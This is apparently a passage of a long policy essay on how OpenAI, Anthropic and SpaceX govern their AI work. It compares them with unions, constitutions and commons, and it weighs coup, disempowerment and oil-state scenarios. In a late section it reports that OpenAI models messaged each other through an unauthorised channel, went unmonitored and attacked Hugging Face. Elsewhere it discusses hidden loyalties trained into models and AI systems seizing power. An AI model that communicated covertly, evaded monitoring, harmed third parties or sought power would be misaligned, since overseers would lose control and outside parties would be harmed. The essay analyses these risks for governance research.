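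The founders' share comes closer to such a test, because it reduced the trust's relative power and the trust's side allowed it. The trustees may have thought that founders who had just defied the Pentagon were the mission's best defenders, but timid trustees would also have allowed it. The empty seats are harder to defend, because the trust could have filled them without having to persuade the founders. It went for months without a director it was entitled to elect and for nearly three years without a full set of trustees.

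## Design features that kept power accountable, and which of them AI developers have

Anthropic's trust could leave its seats empty because nobody outside it had the right to fill them. Some unions, countries and farming villages have found more reliable ways to make powerful people follow the rules, and three well-known studies try to explain how.

### A union with two parties

The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada, is the best-known exception to Michels's iron law. From about 1900, two national parties within the union competed for its top offices. Members voted out sitting presidents in 1938 and 1944, for example, when officials of most American unions rarely faced a serious opponent.

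Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the union for *Union Democracy* (1956), using its voting records and interviews with about 500 members in New York. Printers spent much of their free time together, partly because many of them worked at night. They ran clubs and sports teams without union officials, and there they learned to chair meetings and argued about union politics. An opposition party could therefore find candidates and reach voters without the leaders' help.

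Losing office also cost a printer relatively little, because his trade paid well. Suppose a union official earns 100. Defeat costs him 10 if he can return to a job that pays 90, but 60 if his old job pays 40, as a miner's might. The larger loss gives him a much stronger reason to bend the rules to stay in office.

Few unions could copy the printers. The printers' local unions were older than the national one and guarded their independence, and the parties grew out of a fight over a secret society whose members helped one another into jobs and union posts. Other unions could quickly adopt the printers' election rules, but rules couldn't make their members enjoy each other's company. Lipset and his colleagues were therefore pessimistic about other unions.

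Senior AI researchers share some of the printers' advantages, since they earn a lot, know one another and can easily find other work. But no leading AI developer has a standing opposition with its own candidates for the board. Developers could more easily copy the condition that leaders lose little if they are removed from office. A trustee with a secure career elsewhere is freer to annoy the founders than one who hopes to work for them.

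### Constitutions that bend

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on national constitutions since 1789 for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). A typical constitution lasted about 19 years. Wars, coups and regime changes ended many of them, but how they were written also mattered. Constitutions lasted longer if more groups had helped write or approve them, if they were detailed, and if they were fairly easy to amend.

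The three scholars treat a constitution as a bargain that people can renegotiate. Making a rule harder to change can shorten its life, because people may overthrow the constitution instead of amending it. Suppose a group would spend up to 10 units of effort to change one clause. If amending the constitution takes 5 units and overthrowing it takes 8, the group will amend it. If a stricter procedure raises the effort of amending to 12, the group will overthrow it instead.

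This pattern is a correlation, and peaceful countries may find it easier to write inclusive constitutions. The United States is a large exception to it, because its constitution is short, very hard to amend and more than two centuries old.

AI developers have rewritten their rules much faster than most countries have. OpenAI's original charity ran the research directly for a little over three years, and the capped-profit structure that followed lasted about six and a half years. Anthropic's trust was about three years old when the company added the founders' share. In each case, the company needed money or was preparing to sell shares, and the people who stood to gain from the new rules helped write them.

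### Villages that watch their own members

When people share a pasture, forest or irrigation canal, each gains by taking a little too much, and together they can ruin it. Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that avoided this for centuries. The Swiss village of Törbel had a rule from 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half the money, which gave him a good reason to look for them.

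Ostrom drew eight design principles from such cases. They include clear limits on who may use the resource, a say for users in changing the rules, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Two others are more relevant to AI companies. Those who monitor behaviour should answer to the users, and penalties should start small and rise with repeated or serious offences. Neighbours will impose a small fine on a farmer who cheats in a bad year, but may hesitate to expel him from the pasture.

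In 2023, OpenAI's board had no graduated penalties of the kind Ostrom described. The directors went from private worries to dismissing the chief executive, with no public step in between. The safety committee's requests for more data, and then for delays, look closer to Ostrom's model. Guardians might also publish an objection or cut executives' bonuses before trying to dismiss anyone.

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for Ostrom's design principles. However, most of the people an AI developer promises to benefit cannot see what it does the way farmers can see a neighbour's cows.

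All three works study survival. Lipset and his colleagues chose their union because it had stayed competitive, so their study cannot show how many unions with lively clubs and good wages became oligarchies anyway. Ostrom drew her principles from arrangements that had lasted, though she also examined several that had failed. Elkins and his colleagues included constitutions that did not last, which makes theirs the fairest comparison, but they measured how long a text lasted, and a dictator can keep a constitution for decades while ignoring it.

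### Seven features

Together with the histories and experiments, these studies point to seven features worth looking for. The evidence for them varies a lot.

1. Rival centres of power, none of which can abolish the others. The typographers' parties and Sierra Leone's competing ruling families give moderate support, since nobody assigned the rivals at random.
2. Selection by someone other than the incumbents. The evidence comes from a few histories, such as that of the Dutch directors who packed the committee meant to watch them, so it is suggestive at best.
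3. Fixed terms and rotation. Genoa's podestà is the best example, but no study isolates the effect, and Magnum used a term limit to remove Ben & Jerry's guardians. This is weak evidence.
4. An outside enforcer with the money and the will to act. The support is fairly strong, because Brazil's audits seem to have worked mainly through fear of prosecution and similar penalties.
5. Published rules and independent audit. Random assignment in Indonesia and Brazil makes the evidence for audits the strongest of the seven. The evidence for publication alone is weaker.
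6. Amendment that is hard but possible. The study of constitutions gives moderate support.
7. A periodic review that others control, at which a privilege ends unless they renew it. The English East India Company's charter gives mixed support, since early renewals mostly raised money for the government.

### How the developers compare

SpaceX, which owns xAI, is the third company in this comparison. It has a dominant founder and no mission guardian. Its stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a reposted Reuters report.

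| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival centres of power | Weak: nine of the charity's 11 directors also sit on the company's board | Partial: the trust elects four directors and the founders elect three | No: Musk dominates |
| Selection by others | No: the charity's directors choose their successors | No: trustees choose their successors after consulting the company | No |
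| Fixed terms and rotation | No limit in the agreement with California | Weak: trustees serve one-year terms but can renew them without limit | No |
| Outside enforcer | Yes: two attorneys general | Weak: no public official has a special duty to enforce the trust | Only for investors and ordinary law |
| Published rules and independent audit | Partial: the state agreement is public, but the safety committee's contract is not | Partial: the prospectus describes the structure, but nobody audits the trust | Accounts only |
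| Hard but possible amendment | Hard for investors, easier for the charity's own board | Hard: several groups must agree | Easy for Musk |
| Periodic review by others | No: officials hold regular meetings, but nothing expires | No: the founders decide whether to give up control after ten years | No |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets outsiders choose who holds power, and neither has a review that could end anyone's power. Incumbents have the most to lose from these two features, so it isn't surprising that both companies left them out. OpenAI does best on outside enforcement, which it accepted because it began as a charity and needed California and Delaware not to sue.

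Of the AI developers, Anthropic has the best claim to having rival centres of power, provided that those centres act as rivals. But the founders have stayed united since they left OpenAI in 2020, as Ya Libnan notes, and they helped choose the first trustees. Daniela Amodei is the company's president, chairs its board and sits on the committee that vets one of the trust's seats.

It is also uncertain how long the founders' share could last. Ya Libnan, describing a September draft, reports that it starts to expire when two or fewer "co-founders or their successors" remain. If members can name successors, founder control could outlive all seven founders. Lichtenberg, describing the October filing, mentions only the founders, not successors.

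OpenAI's published safety rules are out of date. Its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, still dated from April 2025 when Not For Private Gain reviewed it in September 2026. The framework therefore did not mention the new corporate structure or the safety committee's right to stop a release. It also lacked safeguards for models with critical capabilities, although OpenAI had already put its Astra model in that category for cyberattacks. OpenAI had promised an update in August.

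Investors in a founder-controlled company can still do well, but they have little chance to correct a founder who ignores a warning. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, shareholders raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. An independent board might have made the same mistake, but someone could have replaced its members.

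### How few people can decide

The table above doesn't show how many people it takes to use each power. The following calculation gives the smallest group that can make each of four decisions. It assumes that every seat is full, everyone votes and a simple majority is enough unless the documents require more. A large investor counts as one person because its chief executive can usually decide how it votes.

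At OpenAI, six of the charity's 11 directors can choose the company's whole board. At Anthropic, three of the five trustees can fill three of the board's seven seats. To fill a fourth, which would make a majority, they also need the nominating committee's approval. If that committee has three members, two must agree, so choosing a majority takes five people in all.

Vacancies in these groups concentrate power, even if nobody intends that. When the trust had only three members, two could act for it.

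Removing a guardian could mean replacing its members or ending its powers. If OpenAI's charity can dismiss its directors by majority vote, six of them can remove the other five. Those six could also surrender the charity's special shares, though the attorneys general might sue. At Anthropic, three trustees can decline to renew the terms of the other two. Ending the trust voluntarily would take seven people: those three trustees and four of the company's seven directors.

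Shareholders are a separate route to changing Anthropic's trust arrangement. Morley and colleagues explain that the 2023 design allowed three kinds of amendment: by agreement between the trustees and shareholders; by agreement between the trustees and directors, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board; or by a large majority of shareholders acting alone. The listing documents reportedly delay the shareholders' power to abolish the trust until the founders' control ends. Without the final threshold and a full list of shareholders, nobody can calculate the smallest group of shareholders that could use this power.

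Amending OpenAI's purpose requires the charity's written approval and, under ordinary Delaware rules, a proposal from the company's board and a majority of the shareholders' votes. Six of the charity's directors could give the approval and appoint a willing company board. In October 2025 the charity held 26% of the shares and Microsoft held 27%, a combined 53%, so seven parties (the six directors and Microsoft) could amend the purpose. If new shares have since cut each stake by a tenth, the combined stake is only 47.7%, and they would need an eighth party, another shareholder, to vote with them.

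At Anthropic, six people could pass the amendment, or nine if the charter also requires the trust's consent, which would add three trustees. Four directors must propose the amendment, and four founders can then direct 50.1% of the vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei belong to both groups. The other four people are two founders, the third director elected by the founders, and one director elected by the trust.

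A chief executive can usually hold back a model alone, so a check on his power requires someone else who can stop a release he wants. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks, but chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough, as Stokel-Walker explains. The safety committee of OpenAI's charity can overrule that decision, and three members are enough to do so if the committee has five. At Anthropic, four of the seven directors could order the executives to stop a release.

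| Decision | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing most directors | 6 charity directors | 5: three trustees and two committee members | 1: Musk |
| Removing the guardians | 6, to dismiss colleagues or give up control | 3 to drop two trustees; 7 to end the trust | No guardians |
| Amending the purpose | 7: six charity directors and Microsoft | 6: four founders, two of them directors, and two other directors | 1: Musk |
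| Halting a release against the chief executive's wishes | 3 committee members | 4 directors | Nobody, since Musk is chief executive |

The SpaceX column assumes that Musk's votes are enough to elect the board and amend the charter.

These numbers are small for companies that say they serve all of humanity, though much better than one. The differences between them also matter less than they seem to, because independence matters too. Six people who chose one another and run the company offer less protection than three who have never met its managers. Anthropic's requirement that six people agree to change its purpose is the most reassuring, because one of them must be a director elected by the trust. The trustees can protect the mission by choosing that director carefully and replacing anyone who wavers, provided they learn of the proposed change in time.

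KSL reports another backstop at Anthropic. Even if the trust's special share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those provisions only require directors to balance the mission against profit, so the new holder could elect directors who gave profit most of the weight.

### What the safeguards cost

Investors are poor at protecting a public mission, but they notice some kinds of misconduct. If directors overpaid a supplier in which they held shares, investors would lose money, and at an ordinary company they could vote the directors out at the next election. OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened this check without giving any other group the power to vote out the mission's guardians. Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals" because they act for others but answer to nobody.

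Investors seem increasingly willing to accept shares that give them little say. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to Jay Ritter's figures, cited by Lichtenberg. Guardians probably can't rely on investors to penalize a company for giving outsiders too few votes.

Rivalry among bodies with veto power protects a charter from a power grab, but each extra veto could also hold up an urgent repair. Suppose a safety measure needs approval from five bodies, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing. If they decide independently, the measure has only a 59% chance of passing (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59).

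A company can reduce this problem by letting any one of the five bodies pause a release but requiring several to agree before it resumes. This would cause more false alarms. If each body had a 2% chance of pausing a safe model by mistake, about one launch in ten would be delayed needlessly. The delays might be worth it for a developer that releases a major model every few months, but not if they gave rivals a permanent lead.

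The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that some of these powers should not belong to boards. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since 12 May 2026, and the company was not running its tools for monitoring the models' reasoning on the tests involved. A committee of part-time directors could not have watched those tests hour by hour. An engineer with clear authority to shut them down and protection from punishment for doing so might have stopped the attack. The committee could then have decided whether and when testing should resume.

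### Reforms proposed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent proposals would make existing oversight bodies easier to monitor. The group Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI's first annual report on its mission to include the contract that sets out the safety committee's rights and the document in which the charity's board defined its authority. The group also asks how the committee learned of the incidents before the Hugging Face attack, whether it reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and how much money and staff it has. It says the charity needs an independent chief executive and that OpenAI should disclose whether its board has its own lawyers.

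Details of unreleased models and security failures could help attackers, and committee members might speak less freely if they expected their discussions to become public. OpenAI could meet both objections by publishing the contract now and delaying sensitive details. The company would also write the report itself, which is a more serious weakness. In the Indonesian villages Olken studied, less money went missing when officials knew the government would audit them, so the attorneys general would also need someone to check OpenAI's account.

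loops called for Anthropic's trust agreement and voting agreement to be made public. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) argues more broadly that the company's mission "needs machinery". The company lacks, for example, a written rule on who decides when executives and directors disagree about a release. The board could presumably adopt one without changing the charter, but sending every release to seven part-time directors would be slow, and their decisions would depend on what managers told them.

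In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. This is the right test, because pausing a release is easy when no money is at stake. But investors are poorly suited to run it, since many would prefer that the authority not survive. Trustees could run it themselves by asking managers to plan for a six-month delay, including how the company would pay its suppliers.

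Anthropic has accepted one form of outside monitoring. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as a commitment to host embedded evaluators, but to adopt the rest of a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier" only when the whole industry does. Evaluators who work inside the company can see much more than those who receive a finished report, but they may come to like their hosts or hope for a job there. Brazil's auditors stayed in each municipality for only two weeks, which would be too short to understand an AI model. A reasonable compromise would be to let evaluators stay longer, but rotate them and have someone other than the company pay them.

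Fried and Reiter see a shareholders' failsafe as a way to limit the damage from reckless guardians, and they predict that few companies will choose guardians without one. They also warn regulators not to rely on companies to install guardians voluntarily. Even excellent guardians at one or two developers would achieve little if other companies rushed to sell what those developers had refused to build.

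That argument supports industry-wide rules. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and let employees raise concerns with the company anonymously. It also protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. The law gives every large developer in the state an outside enforcer for a few of its promises, whatever its corporate form.

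The law's weakness is that companies write their own frameworks, and the threat of penalties gives them a reason to promise less. OpenAI's older framework commits the company to working with outsiders to test models. The newer one provides only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input", as Not For Private Gain points out. Legislators could set minimum promises, but would have to keep revising them as the technology changed.

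None of these proposals would change who chooses the overseers. Anthropic could let outside bodies, such as scientific academies, name some of its five trustees. The other three trustees could outvote two outside appointees, but the appointees would at least see what was happening. Three outside appointees would form a majority, and the theory of constitutional change predicts that the incumbents would refuse to give up control. Outsiders would also bring their own interests, and a government that appointed trustees could itself capture the trust.

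Incumbents are more likely to accept such a change when they need something in return. OpenAI's planned listing in 2027 could be such a time, because the company needs money and California will be watching for any loss of the charity's powers. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in advance that the special shares and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing. The attorneys general could also ask for a fixed date on which someone other than the charity's directors reviews how well the directors have used those powers.

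## Whether evidence from the past carries over to AI developers

Institutions have so far needed many people. The Dutch East India Company needed crews to sail its ships, and OpenAI needed researchers to train its models. If AI can do most of this work, a small group might run a company or a state against almost everyone's wishes, and safeguards that worked in the past might fail.

The argument has five steps:

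1. Rulers and owners have needed many people to fight, work and pay taxes.
2. Those people could refuse, so rulers and owners had to give them something in return.
3. AI will do so much of this work that refusal no longer matters.
4. AI systems will obey whoever controls them.
5. No other check will replace the one that people lose.

Hardly anyone disputes that rulers needed people. History can also test whether this need restrained them, but the claims about AI are partly forecasts.

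### Three scenarios from 2025

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could help people seize power deliberately. People who plan a coup normally need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or raise the alarm. AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could replace his staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that an army later uses. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves.

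In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the public could lose control without anybody planning it. People influence governments and companies by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need them. States have educated their citizens and given them more rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. If AI did this work better, a state or company that kept people in charge would fall behind one that did not. Elections and unions might survive but achieve much less. This would be mission drift on a national scale, though a small group could profit from it.

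*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on incentives. Technology companies offer high pay, shares and perks such as free laundry because skilled workers are scarce. Drago and Laine expect firms to stop hiring junior staff first and then automate increasingly senior jobs, so the executives who decide what to automate would be among the last replaced. AI developers would become "the new rentiers", collecting fees from the rest of the economy much as some governments live on oil revenue.

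These are scenarios based on reasoning from incentives and historical comparisons. Nobody has yet observed a state or a large company that could do without people.

### Did needing people restrain the powerful?

The Spanish mine owners in Peru and the landowners of the American South depended on workers but could punish those who refused to work. In Peru, workers seem to have gained leverage only when they could move away or earn wages elsewhere.

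Being needed therefore gives people leverage only if they can safely refuse to cooperate. By that standard, AI researchers have more leverage than almost any other workforce in these histories, and so more of it to lose if their work is automated.

### States that live on oil

The nearest historical parallel is a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes. With this income, it can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a strong police force.

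Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether oil makes countries less democratic. After controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been earlier, he found that a state as reliant on oil exports as Kuwait or Nigeria scored about 1.5 points lower on a 10-point democracy scale than a similar state without oil exports. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, perhaps because farming employs many people and brings governments less money.

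Ross's model also implies that oil does less harm in richer countries. In a country of 20 million people, a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if income per person were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. However, Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. Oil states may have been less democratic for other lasting reasons.

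Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this weakness in 2011 by comparing each country with itself over time, using data going back as far as 1800. They found no sign that oil or minerals held back democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. Then governments seized the oil fields or negotiated better terms.

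From 1940 to 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross found that oil had a strong effect in this later period even when they compared each country with itself over time. Splitting data after seeing it can produce patterns that mean little, but this result held for any dividing year from 1982 to 1990.

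Later studies suggest that the effect depends on who already holds power. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined earlier results and found that oil was associated with less democracy overall, but that the link varied widely by region and institutions. *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that windfalls left democracies unchanged. In a sample of 100 developing countries, Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found an apparent oil curse when they ignored the democratic institutions that countries already had. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Guyana began producing oil much more recently, and *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) found that an enormous discovery had not fundamentally changed its politics.

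Schmoll and Swenson say in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, but they see substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. The safest conclusion is probably that oil money seems to do more to keep dictators in power than to turn democracies into dictatorships.

None of these studies covers companies. But if AI developers follow the same pattern, the rules in force when their leaders stop needing most of their staff could last a long time. Employees and the public would do better to win stronger safeguards while the leaders still need their cooperation.

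Oil's political effects also depended on who received the income. AI income goes first to private companies, as most oil income did before the 1970s, when Andersen and Ross found no strong resource curse. A government would resemble an oil state only if it drew much of its revenue from AI. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes, which averaged 11.5% in rich countries in 2022. By comparison, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia 75%.

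*Position* (2026) proposes that governments tax the use of AI before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The tax could pay for public services while people still have the votes to demand them. It would also make governments more dependent on AI companies, which could make them less willing to regulate those companies.

### Would a staff revolt still work?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, but it is harder to tell how much of their research it could do alone. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report on this risk for not adequately supporting its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, and METR thought the sample and questions were too weak to show much. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

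A company whose AI writes most of its code may still depend heavily on its researchers. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, argues that a large rise in code output does not bring an equal rise in research progress, because other work becomes the bottleneck. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made it instant, research could at most double in speed. A person would still have to do the other half, such as choosing experiments and judging results.

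AI's effect on a staff revolt depends on how many people the company still needs. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and 900 threaten to leave. If the remaining 100 can do only a tenth of the work, the leaders will probably have to negotiate. If AI lets those 100 do all of it, the leaders can let the others go. They could also choose the 100 in advance for their loyalty. At OpenAI in 2023, only a few dozen employees did not sign the letter demanding Altman's return, and they could hardly have run the company alone.

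But each of the few researchers a company still needed would have more leverage. If each of the 100 had knowledge that the models lacked, ten of them might be able to stop the work, and Olson's theory predicts that ten people will organise more easily than 900. They would also be cheaper to buy off. Automation could therefore shift power from the staff as a whole to a small group that might want control for itself.

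Company leaders would not always gain when staff lost leverage. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used their leverage to overturn the nonprofit board's decision to dismiss the chief executive. A board that did not fear a walkout could dismiss a chief executive more easily, if it could take control of the company's AI systems before the executive used them to resist.

Anthropic's employee vote is a formal right, so it could survive even if the company no longer needed most of its staff. But if only current employees can vote, managers could shape the electorate by deciding whom to hire and keep. With a smaller staff, fewer people would also be in a position to notice dangers. California's protection for employees who report catastrophic risks achieves little if only the executives responsible for a danger know about it.

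No developer has published an estimate of how long it could keep training and releasing models after losing 90% of its staff. That estimate would be a better measure of employees' leverage than the share of code that AI writes.

### Will the AI systems obey?

A leader who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI. Someone trying to capture an AI company could not safely rely on systems that behaved like the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, though developers are working to make their models more obedient.

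In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that someone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for AI systems with aims of their own to take power instead. The plotter would have to trust the AI and would have few people to control it. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would not protect the public, who could lose control either way.

Developers can also train models to refuse to help with a coup, which would restore part of the check that soldiers and officials once provided. This protection depends on who can retrain the model. If the chief executive can order a version without the refusal without anyone else finding out, the training doesn't protect the public from him, though it still guards against misuse by customers.

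Even obedient AI would not automatically give its owner control. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Stalin would count as the cleverest person in history. But his power depended on a party and police force that carried out his orders. A developer's leaders might have excellent advice from AI and still lack legal authority, weapons or public support.

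### Pressures that earlier elites did not face

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that the paper includes feedback that worsens the danger but omits feedback that could slow it. People may organise against AI because of what they expect it to do, long before it can replace them. In one small example, charities and former employees campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and helped keep the nonprofit in control.

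Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making resistance harder. Neither side has measured which force is stronger. Jedlička offers historical comparisons and lists ways that society could change course, but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is.

Competition lets employees and customers leave for a rival. Todd (2026) estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. A leading developer can therefore lose its position quickly. But such unequal growth could also end the competition. If two companies started level and one grew tenfold a year while the other grew 3.5-fold, the first would be about eight times larger after two years. Growth this fast is unlikely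 to last, though a developer whose AI sped up its own research might keep its lead for longer.

A developer that no longer needed many researchers would still need chips, electricity and data centres, most of which other companies supply. A supplier could stop deliveries, much as a soldier could refuse an order. But Anthropic's suppliers earn more when it grows, and several own shares in it, so they are more likely to object to a costly delay than to a dangerous release.

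Stock market rules require Anthropic to tell investors far more than the Dutch East India Company told its shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus, for instance, discloses the founders' special votes. But these rules exist to protect investors, who may welcome a company needing fewer staff. They do not require Anthropic to disclose whether its employees could still stop a decision that endangered the public.

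Governments are also watching AI developers closely and can act fast, as the United States did in June 2026 when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Officials can do this without the support of a developer's staff, but they need enough independent expertise to know when to intervene. A government that relied on the developer's AI for its defence and administration might also hesitate, as the Dutch States General did.
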